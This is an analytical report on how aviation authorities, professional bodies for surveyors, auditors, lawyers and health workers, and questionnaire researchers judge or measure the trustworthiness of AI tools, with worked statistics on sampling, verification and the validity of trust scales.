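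Aviation has gone furthest in specifying the evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to those requirements. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

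In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) groups trustworthiness under four themes: AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight and human factors, and ethics and societal acceptance. AI assurance requires evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker claims it works. For example, a camera system that recognises runways might have a domain limited to paved runways in daylight with visibility above two kilometres, and the claim that it is trustworthy would apply only in those conditions.

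EASA also sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026, the agency released the third issue of its concept paper as a proposal for comment (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends EASA's technical guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is wary of this direction. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

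EASA told Halldale that the November proposal would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system's function may be and bar safety-related systems from learning in service. A system that kept learning in the aircraft would gradually become different from the one that passed the tests. Makers can still improve a model, but they must train it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

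Tests alone cannot supply all the evidence. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which such a run has a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 test landings without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 landings. Under existing guidance for large aeroplanes, catastrophic failures should be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the same confidence by testing alone would take roughly three billion flight hours without a failure.

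EASA therefore also asks for other kinds of evidence in its guidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes three: a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, verification against a formal specification, and proof that the model stays stable across its whole domain, including rare cases. Mathematical proof can supply some of this evidence. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

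Makers must also show that the domain contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) discusses one method, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data and the model's behaviour in each. Six conditions, such as light, distance and angle, with ten steps for each, produce a million boxes, and twelve conditions produce a trillion. An industry standard from the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE could help makers show compliance, but it was still a draft in October 2026, with publication due on 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

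In aviation, makers supply evidence that an AI system is trustworthy and authorities examine it, with stricter demands where a failure would do more harm. Even here, no single score separates trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones. EASA has also gathered aviation professionals' opinions of AI, but a favourable opinion cannot replace any of the makers' evidence.

### One tool, two uses

EASA's September paper recommends that the effort spent on assurance increase with the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It applies this principle to tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification (formal approval for a particular use) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is guidance in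 a conference paper and is not binding.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists inspection support for aircraft maintenance among the uses of AI. A hypothetical tool that examines photographs of engine blades for cracks might miss 10 percent of cracked blades, while a human inspector would miss 5 percent.

In the first workshop, the inspector examines every blade before seeing the tool's results, and the workshop removes any blade that the inspector or the tool flags. A cracked blade gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, that happens to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of cracked blades, or 5 in every 1,000.

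In the second workshop, the inspector examines only the blades that the tool flags. Of 1,000 cracked blades, the tool misses 100 and the inspector misses 45 of the other 900, so 145 get through.

Both workshops use the same software with the same accuracy, and their inspectors might give it the same trust rating. Under EASA's principle, the first workshop may not need to have the tool qualified. The second needs it qualified to a level that matches the danger of a blade breaking in flight, and a tool that misses one crack in ten would be unlikely to reach that level.

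The words "fully" and "independently" both matter. The second inspector checks every alarm and may feel that this is verification, but safety depends on the blades the tool passed, which nobody checks. The calculation for the first workshop assumes that the inspector's misses are independent of the tool's. If both tend to overlook the same hairline cracks, as many as 50 in 1,000 could get through. The number could rise further if inspectors saw the tool's verdict first and looked less carefully at blades it had passed.

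With full verification, the first workshop catches more cracks than an inspector would alone but saves no inspection time, so its managers will be tempted to let inspectors skip the blades that the tool has passed. The workshop could drift from the first use into the second with no change to its software or paperwork, so only someone who observed how inspectors worked would notice. EASA's framework allows for such observation. Its paper warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system, and Waller's slides move over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, the theme that covers training, alerts and overrides.

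For EASA, then, an AI system needs more evidence as people rely on it more. If a firm reported growing reliance on its AI as a success, an aviation authority would also ask whether the evidence for the system had grown to match.

### What researchers mean by the word

Regulators might look to academic research for a tested measure of trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers use the term at AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. It found 235 full articles from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", and analysed the 43 that engaged with the idea closely enough.

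These articles mention openness far more often than performance. The journal version of *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* reports that 21 of the 43 mention transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, 12 mention accountability and 12 mention explainability. Only three mention reliability and three mention safety, the properties an aviation authority would insist on first. The choice of conferences explains part of the imbalance, since engineers who test reliability often publish elsewhere. Even so, a hospital that bought a tool because researchers had called it "trustworthy" might get a system that is well documented but not accurate.

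The articles also mix up trust and trustworthiness in their measurements. Some use accuracy figures, while others use questionnaires or count how often participants agree with the AI.

In 34 of the 43 articles, the reviewers found no explicit attempt to check the measures by either verification or validation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system has the specified properties, and validation means confirming this under real conditions of use. (The review's discussion section puts the gap at "nearly half", which doesn't match this count.) About a third of the articles are normative, concerned with what trustworthiness ought to mean, and can't fairly be expected to include test results, but they cannot account for all 34. Of the nine articles that did attempt a check, five used a survey, the most common method, which captures only perceived trustworthiness.

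Mehrotra and colleagues also doubt that companies will signal honestly how good their products are. When users trust a product too much, an honest signal would lower their trust and probably the company's sales. In aviation, an authority examines the maker's evidence to address this conflict of interest. In most other professions, individual practitioners must do much of the checking themselves and remain answerable for the result.

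## What professional regulators require before relying on AI

A surveyor, auditor or lawyer who uses an AI system is responsible for the resulting work, even if someone else built the system. Professional bodies therefore regulate the user's judgement by setting rules on what members must check before they act on an output, who takes responsibility for it and what record they keep. These rules differ widely in how much members must check, and few require anyone to measure how often the AI is wrong.

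### Surveying: a written decision and a named surveyor

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates people who value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* by Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), has applied to members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same.

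The standard covers only AI outputs that have a "material impact" on a surveying service. A surveyor has to consider whether the output can influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. RICS gives three examples of material impact: a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, a draft of a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. Software that books meeting rooms would normally fall outside the standard.

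A firm that decides its use of AI will have a material impact must record that decision and its reasons. The standard does not require a record if the firm decides the impact will not be material. If a surveyor wrongly treats an AI summary as background reading, there may therefore be no record that it was used.

If the impact is material, the firm must explain in writing why AI is the most appropriate tool, keep a register of its systems and review a list of risks at least every quarter. Before buying a system, it must ask the supplier questions that include how accurate and diverse the training data is. The standard's minimum list of questions doesn't include how often the finished system gives wrong answers. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system for its purpose, but as the standard is worded, it could comply by recording that no one had tested it.

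The surveyor then has to decide whether the output is reliable. RICS expects professional judgement here, which it defines as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. The decision must be in writing and must cover:

- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including the reliability of the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen it
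- the effect of the concerns on the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether it can reasonably serve its purpose

Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, give the example of an AI lease summary that misses an unusual break clause (a term that lets one side end the lease early). A surveyor writing a decision on whether to rely on such a summary might assume that the scanned lease is complete. Her main concern might be that the tool overlooks unusual clauses, as it has before. She could lessen that concern by reading the break clause and the service charge terms in the original lease. She might then conclude that the summary is good enough for a rental valuation but not for advice on ending the lease.

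An appropriately qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise this document and accept responsibility for the use of the output. This gives the client someone to hold to account and the surveyor a reason to check the output carefully. But a signature doesn't make the output more accurate, and a surveyor who signs 30 of these documents a day may start copying the wording from one to the next.

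If the surveyor decides that an output is not fit for use, the firm must tell the client in writing and give reasons. A client learns of a favourable decision only by asking. The written notice protects clients from unreliable work, but it may also discourage surveyors from rejecting outputs, because telling the client is awkward.

Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands use "reliability" for AI outputs and "trust and confidence" for the attitude of clients. They describe transparency as crucial for maintaining that trust, so firms must tell clients in advance when they will use AI and for what purpose. Sawhney and colleagues add that an AI output is not advice until a professional has interpreted it and taken responsibility for it. RICS therefore wants to protect trust in the surveyor. Firms don't have to find out whether disclosure maintains that trust. A client may trust the surveyor less after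 learning that software drafted her valuation, but she would still be entitled to know.

### How much a dip sample can show

When a firm uses AI to produce outputs in large numbers, RICS accepts that writing a decision on each one is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm must instead check "randomised dip samples" at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for all the outputs. The standard doesn't set the sample size, the interval or the error rate that a firm may tolerate.

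These omissions matter because small samples prove little. Imagine a firm that produces 2,000 automated valuations a month, checks 30 at random and finds no mistakes. The formula for test landings without a failure applies here too, with *p* as the proportion of valuations that are wrong:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.095.

The firm can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 190 of its 2,000 valuations, or just under 10 percent, are wrong.

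| Outputs checked, all correct | Error rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The true error rate may be close to zero. But if the tool got 2 percent of valuations wrong, more than half of all samples of 30 would still contain no errors (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). The firm could send out 40 wrong valuations a month while its quality records showed none.

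If the firm finds one mistake among the 30, the error rate could be as high as about 15 percent. The standard doesn't specify whether the firm should then check more valuations, stop using the tool, or correct the mistake and carry on.

Firms can learn more from the same number of checks by combining samples. Thirty clean checks a month for ten months make 300, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 1 percent, provided that neither the tool nor the mix of properties has changed. Firms can also sample difficult cases separately, because random samples may miss them. If 3 percent of the properties are listed buildings, about 40 percent of random samples of 30 will contain none. These limits also assume that the checker notices every mistake. If a checker sees the AI's figure first and notices only half of the mistakes, an error rate of up to 19 percent is still possible after 30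 clean checks.

RICS had reason to avoid fixed numbers because the standard covers many kinds of work in every country where its members practise, and any single figure would be too strict for some of it and too lax for the rest. But RICS could have required each firm to choose a tolerable error rate and derive its sample size from that. A firm that chose 5 percent would need 59 checks with no errors, and one that chose 1 percent would need 299. Firms would still use professional judgement to choose the rate, but clients and RICS could see what they had chosen.

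### Audit: "appropriate confidence"

Auditors check companies' accounts and aim for reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatements, so they are used to working with imperfect evidence. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has published two sets of guidance on AI, but the binding requirements are still those in the existing auditing and quality management standards.

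The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) deals mainly with documentation. An audit firm should keep a central record of what each tool does, when its use is appropriate, how the firm tested it and why the firm is confident it works. The file for an individual audit should show which version of the tool the team used, what they entered and what they did with the results. If the team checks every output against the cited source, it may document less about the tool, much as EASA asks for less assurance when people fully verify a tool's output. The FRC also warns that too much documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more.

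A fictional case in the same guidance shows that checking an output can involve more than accepting or rejecting it. An AI tool searches a retailer's journals, the individual entries in its accounts, for signs of fraud. It flags some entries because their amounts are unusual for that description and time of day. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, but they still have to understand why the tool flagged the entries, and they realise that similar entries it did not flag may be riskier. They find that the transactions are genuine but someone recorded the descriptions wrongly. A log of how often auditors agreed with the tool's flags would not capture this work.

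The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It asks firms to obtain "appropriate confidence" in the quality of a tool's output. How much confidence is appropriate depends on how auditors will use the output. They need less confidence in a list of suggested questions for a meeting than in a figure that will serve as audit evidence.

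Confidence in an AI tool's output can come from the tool's design, certification (testing it for a particular use), staff training and rules, and human review. Stronger measures in one area can justify lighter ones in another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, reviewers may be able to check less. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are less informative about the tool's output, so reviewers may need to check more.

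ICAEW, an accountancy body, advises auditors to start with the worked examples, in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). In one, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings:

1. Software divides the minutes into labelled passages so that the summary can cite its sources.
2. A language model summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings and combines the results.
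3. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts.
4. Training warns auditors that the tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong.
5. The auditor reads the minutes and checks the summary against them.

Much of the confidence comes from the final step, in which the auditor reads the minutes. The firm considered whether a more complex system might make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would perform consistently enough. Because the auditor reads the minutes anyway, the firm can tolerate more mistakes in testing. The summary helps the auditor concentrate on the most relevant passages and may include something the auditor would have missed.

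In the other example, the auditor relies far more on the tool. The tool searches a company's sales contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue incorrectly, such as refund terms or contingent payments. It gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. Nobody checks the tool's classification contract by contract, so the firm depends on its earlier tests of the tool. The FRC describes performance in those tests as "a good proxy" for performance in use.

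The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the whole audit would still be less likely to go wrong than with the alternatives. For example, suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, 40 of them high-risk, and its auditor has time to test 60. If the auditor's usual method of choosing contracts finds 20 of the 40 and the tool finds 30, the tool improves the audit even though it misses ten. This is a good argument against demanding perfection from AI, but it works only if the firm has compared the tool with its existing method. The FRC expects testing but leaves the tolerable number and seriousness of errors to professional judgement, so two firms could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

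The tool is also instructed to refer a contract to a person when it is uncertain. This helps only if the tool tends to be uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and the FRC lists overconfidence among the problems firms should test for. The firm in the example therefore tests the tool on some deliberately ambiguous contracts. Auditors are also supposed to watch for signs that the contracts the tool passed over are riskier than expected, although they have less occasion to examine those.

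The word "confidence" has two meanings in the FRC's publications. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as building confidence in the use of AI, a general attitude that good publicity could also improve. "Appropriate confidence" in an output needs grounds that an auditor can produce, such as test results, and should fall when those grounds weaken. This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. The FRC suggests that firms recertify a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, or after they notice problems, which would give them a reason to revise their confidence.

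### Law: how much to verify

The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' association, publishes ethics opinions that state bars often follow but don't have to. Its main guidance on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a later opinion that draws on Opinion 512, explains that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work.

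Opinion 512 is more permissive about verification. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly when a lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar adopted this passage and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) objects to both pieces of advice and argues that lawyers should independently verify every output. Tools change constantly, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability, and Opinion 512 itself calls them "a rapidly moving target". The opinion also cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those figures describe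 tools from 2024 or earlier and may be a poor guide to current ones, but past experience with a tool can become outdated in the same way.

A lawyer who has looked up 30 of a tool's citations and found them all genuine can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 10 percent of its citations are false. Even if the true rate were 1 percent, nearly one in five briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). A lawyer who has never noticed an invented case, but has never looked one up, has no evidence that the tool's citations are genuine.

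Opinion 512 is more reasonable about using AI to generate ideas. A poor idea does little harm if the lawyer researches it before using it. But the same sentence also covers any tool made for legal practice, including research tools whose false citations could end up in court.

The opinion also suggests that a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if the tool has accurately summarised a subset of them. The National Law Review points out that this leaves out how much is at stake, whether the subset is representative and whether the tool has changed since the test. The FRC's contract example covers much of this, because the firm tests varied contracts, sets criteria for using the tool and decides how much assurance it needs from the procedure.

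In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. In August it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Under the notice, solicitors should make sure that every case they cite to a court is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it supports their argument, and relying on AI is no defence if a citation is false. The notice also calls for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" to AI, which could allow lighter checks on less important work.

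Supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. The SRA's *Effective supervision guidance* advises supervisors to know the matters their staff are handling, to monitor a "meaningful sample" of the work, or both, depending on the risk. Sampling can show whether a junior lawyer generally checks citations, but it is a poor way to keep false ones out of court. A supervisor who reviews one in five filings at random will, on average, not see four-fifths of those containing false citations.

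The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers, issued guidance on AI in May. Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the regulator considers free tools generally unsuitable for legal work and holds barristers personally responsible for any inaccuracies. The Board also wants them to treat agentic AI with "absolute caution", according to Taddia (2026). The Bar Council represents barristers, and its *Updated guidance on generative AI for the Bar* lists anthropomorphism, or treating software as if it were a person, among the risks. A barrister who believed a chatbot was being honest with her would be trusting it in Baier's sense, although it has no goodwill to rely on.

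Judges have the strictest rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires them to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before using or relying on it, and to always read the underlying documents. It recommends AI for finding material that a judge would recognise as correct and advises against using it to research anything the judge cannot verify independently, so AI is less useful to judges on unfamiliar subjects.

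Judges don't generally have to describe how they did their research, and lawyers who use AI responsibly don't usually have to tell the court. The Bar Council has agreed that lawyers' use of AI requires no new court rules. Regulators therefore hear about the failures but not about the many uses that cause no trouble. The 42 reports to the SRA can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many times solicitors used AI that year.

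### Does checking cancel the saving?

Critics may ask what professionals gain from using AI if they have to verify everything. They could cite the board-minutes tool, because the auditor still reads all the minutes.

Professionals who fully verify an AI tool's output save time mainly when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding 12 relevant cases might take a lawyer four hours. If an AI tool suggests the cases, the lawyer can check them in about two hours by spending ten minutes reading the important passages of each. Omissions are harder to check for. To find out whether an AI summary of a 60-page lease has left out an important clause, a surveyor has to read the lease, which takes nearly as long as doing the job without AI.

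For other work, regulators can reply that checking should be proportionate to the risk. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile when

chance of an error × loss if it goes unnoticed > cost of the check.

Suppose that 1 percent of a tool's outputs are wrong and a check costs £50. An error in a mortgage valuation might cost £20,000, which makes the expected loss £200, so the firm should check. The firm can skip the check on an internal note, where an error might cost £500 and the expected loss is only £5. The loss has to include harm to clients and courts, because a firm that counted only its own losses would check too little.

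This reply is sound, but it depends on knowing the chance of an error, which surveyors and lawyers generally don't have to measure. Without that figure, staff may call their checking "proportionate" when it is only as much as they have time for. A firm could get the figure by checking everything for the first few months and counting the mistakes it corrects.

### Health: confidence as an aim, with principles to follow

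The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the UK bodies that regulate or register health and social care professionals. On 17 September 2026, the PSA and 38 of these bodies published a joint statement of intent, committing to develop shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI to protect patients and support public confidence (PSA, 2026). The statement doesn't include the principles themselves, so it doesn't yet give a nurse or doctor a test to apply.

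It is difficult to decide who should answer for mistakes. In material from a workshop with the University of Bristol, the PSA (2026) asked whether responsibility lies with the professional who uses the AI, the employer, the developer or the regulator. For surveyors, RICS requires a named individual to accept responsibility. That is fair when the surveyor can choose whether to rely on the output. It would be less fair to a nurse like Melissa Beebe, who believed she had to follow her hospital's sepsis alert, because she would be responsible for a decision she had little power to change.

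Health regulators have issued more specific guidance on AI, but two recent texts give physiotherapists little specific help in deciding whether to accept an AI system's assessment of a patient. In February, the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates physiotherapists, paramedics and several other professions, joined four other regulators in issuing principles on AI in education and training (HCPC, 2026). The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, issued its first formal statement on AI in June. Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the statement as high-level and quotes the commission as saying that it does not assess or approve specific technologies.

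Melanie Venables, a director at the PSA, says that public and professional confidence in the benefits of AI rests on safeguards, accountability and consistent expectations. This view sensibly puts protection first, but confidence may not follow. Patients can't respond to safeguards they have never heard of, and one widely reported failure could reduce confidence in hospitals that use AI well. If regulators decide to measure public confidence, they will also have to specify whether they mean confidence in AI, in the professionals who use it or in the regulators themselves.

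### The requirements compared

Professional regulators mostly use the word "trust" for the attitude of clients and the public towards a profession. For AI outputs, they prefer words such as "reliability" and "accuracy". Firms could measure these qualities but often don't have to.

| Profession and source | Word used | Who must judge | Record | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors: Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands | "Reliability" of outputs; clients' "trust and confidence" | A named surveyor | Written decision on reliability; registers of systems and risks | Dip samples for high-volume work, with no set size or error limit |
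| Auditors: FRC | "Appropriate confidence" in outputs | The firm's technical team and the auditor | Central record of the tool; its use noted on the audit file | Tests of the tool; the firm decides what errors to tolerate |
| US lawyers: ABA Opinion 512 | "Reasonable basis for relying" on a tool | The lawyer | None specified | Trial on a subset, in the contract example |
| Solicitors: SRA | "Public trust and confidence" in the profession | The solicitor and any supervisor | None specific to AI, but solicitors must be able to justify their decisions | None |
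| Judges: Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | "Accuracy" of information | The judge | Generally none | None |
| Health and care professionals: PSA | "Public confidence" | Awaiting principles | Awaiting principles | Awaiting principles |

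## Questionnaires and surveys: what a trust score measures

Organisations that aim for public or professional confidence, as the PSA does, will probably measure it with a questionnaire. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust between people and AI also use questionnaires. They suit the definition of trust as an attitude, because nobody can observe an attitude directly. But the score depends heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

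### How researchers build a trust scale

A single question is a shaky measure, because people misread words and tick the wrong box. A scale combines the answers to several questions or statements, called items, so that such accidents partly cancel out. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, built one for members of the public who get health advice from AI:

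1. They defined trust as willingness to follow the advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as avoiding the advice because one expects harm.
2. A language model wrote 60 candidate items. Software removed those that were too alike or fitted poorly with the rest, which left 28.
3. Ten experts rated how relevant each item was, and the researchers kept ten items, five on trust and five on distrust.
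4. Thirty members of the public checked that the wording was clear.
5. In the main test, 385 people in the UK read AI advice about a set of symptoms and then rated it on the scale.

One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and people answer from 1 to 5.

The experts were checking content validity, or whether the items represent what the scale is supposed to measure. The check for clarity also matters. In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) tested their draft scale on nine laypeople. Some took "appropriate methods" to mean ethical methods, while others took it to mean effective ones. One person associated the word "vendor" with food.

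Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why certain answers vary together. In the TAIGHA data, two factors (trust and distrust) explained the answers better than one.

Construct validity requires the score to correlate with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated ones. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship. TAIGHA's trust score correlated at 0.67 with an older trust scale and at 0.00 with the effort people said the task took. Criterion validity requires the score to predict an outcome that matters, such as whether people follow the advice.

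### Why a high alpha is weak evidence

The figure that studies report most often is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale agree with one another. Its standardised form is

α = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. For eight items with an average correlation of 0.53,

α = (8 × 0.53) / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 4.24 / 4.71 ≈ 0.90.

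Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items in a questionnaire, even when the items are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.53 between items, two items give an alpha of 0.69 and 16 items give 0.95. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.30 reach 0.90, well above the 0.70 that researchers often accept.

A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. Larasati and colleagues' final scale has 16 items and an alpha of 0.95, but a model with one factor fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.84 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95. A model with eight factors, including perceived reliability, helpfulness and faith, fitted well.

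Alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust, because the formula doesn't depend on what they are about. Eight questions about how attractive a tool's interface looks could easily have an average correlation of 0.53, which would give the same alpha of 0.90.

Alpha also does not depend on whether people's trust is deserved. If a publicity campaign raised every answer nurses gave about a sepsis alert by one point, the correlations between items would stay the same, and so would alpha. The nurses would report more trust in an alert that was no more accurate.

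### Separating trust from distrust

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale for automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven items concern trust and five concern distrust, including one on whether the system behaves in an "underhanded manner". Larasati and colleagues note that its developers did not establish its validity. Later researchers have often reworded this scale and similar ones. Scharowski cites an estimate that more than half of studies change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few check whether the altered version still works.

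*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2000 scale on AI. In an online experiment, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated both. Their answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, rather than the single factor that the scale's developers had proposed. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and distrust.

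Combining trust and distrust ratings into a single score can hide differences between people. Suppose two doctors rate their trust and distrust of a diagnostic tool, each from 1 to 7. The first has used it for a year, has seen it succeed and fail, and scores 5 for both. The second has barely thought about it and scores 2 for both. A researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that 5 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, and averages them with the trust ratings, which gives both doctors a score of 4.

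The first doctor's answers may be close to what professional scepticism requires, but a hospital aiming for high trust and low distrust would count them as a failure.

Trust and distrust may appear as two factors partly because people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones. In the TAIGHA study the two had a correlation of −0.84, so people who trusted the advice more generally distrusted it less. Still, reporting both scores takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers combine them later without losing the information that a single score would hide.

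### Trust, or an opinion of the system?

Kopka and colleagues take up an argument by the psychologist Nadine Schlicker and co-authors that most trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness. These scales measure whether people think a tool is accurate, for example, and not whether they are willing to act on its advice. A patient may doubt a chatbot's accuracy but be willing to follow its advice because she can't get an appointment with a doctor.

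TAIGHA's developers tried to avoid this problem by asking about one piece of advice and how people felt about following it. They only partly succeeded, because the item "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health" still measures a judgement about the advice.

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues designed the PT-LLM-8 scale to measure the perceived trustworthiness of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots (*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*). People rate the model they use most from 0 to 10 on accuracy, privacy, fairness, safety, consistency across topics, clear explanations, response to feedback and compliance with the law. Confusingly, every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will". Among 752 users in the UK, the average correlation between items was 0.55, which gives an alpha of 0.91.

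A single factor explained most of the pattern in these answers, which is odd given how different the eight properties are. Ratings of accuracy and privacy had a correlation of 0.66, even though users can look up some of the facts a chatbot gives them but can hardly ever see how the company stores their data. Perhaps some products are better at both, but people may also form one general impression of a product and answer every question from it. A law firm worried about client confidentiality would learn little from the total score and more from the privacy item, which had the lowest average, 5.9 out of 10.

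The sample also leaves out the people with the least trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues included only people who used a model almost daily or relied on it significantly, so someone who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience could not take part.

Agreement with some items would be worrying in a professional setting. In Larasati and colleagues' scale, people score higher on trust if they agree that, when unsure about a result, "I believe in the AI system rather than myself". The scale is for laypeople, who may be right to defer to a good medical tool. A surveyor who agreed with this statement would have trouble justifying her written decisions on reliability to RICS. This item and the second "faith" item were two of only three, out of 16, that independently predicted how much trust people reported when asked directly. If professionals use the word "trust" in the same way, a campaign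 to raise their trust scores could encourage deference.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

The TAIGHA study directly compared what people said with what they did. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms and chose emergency care, seeing a doctor within days, or looking after the problem at home. They then read the AI's advice and chose again. 146 participants had first chosen differently from the AI's recommendation, so they could show reliance by switching to it.

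| Measure | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |

Suppose half of all participants switch, and participants are split into equal high-trust and low-trust groups. With a correlation of 0.35, about 67 percent of the high-trust group would switch, compared with about 33 percent of the low-trust group. Trust scores would help predict who switched, but the predictions would still be wrong for about one person in three.

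TAIGHA did better than the older scale, as expected, since its questions are about the specific advice, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The result for general trust in technology is consistent with earlier studies, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports also found that people's general propensity to trust does not predict their reliance. A hospital that surveys its staff on their attitude to technology will therefore learn little about how they will respond to a particular alert.

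Even 0.35 may be too high an estimate of how well trust predicts behaviour. Participants filled in the scale after making their final choice, and someone who has just followed advice has a reason to say they trust it. *Adjust for Trust* uses a better order, comparing the trust people report after one decision with what they do in the next. Kopka and colleagues also counted every switch as reliance, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a scale that predicted switching perfectly could predict over-reliance just as well as good judgement.

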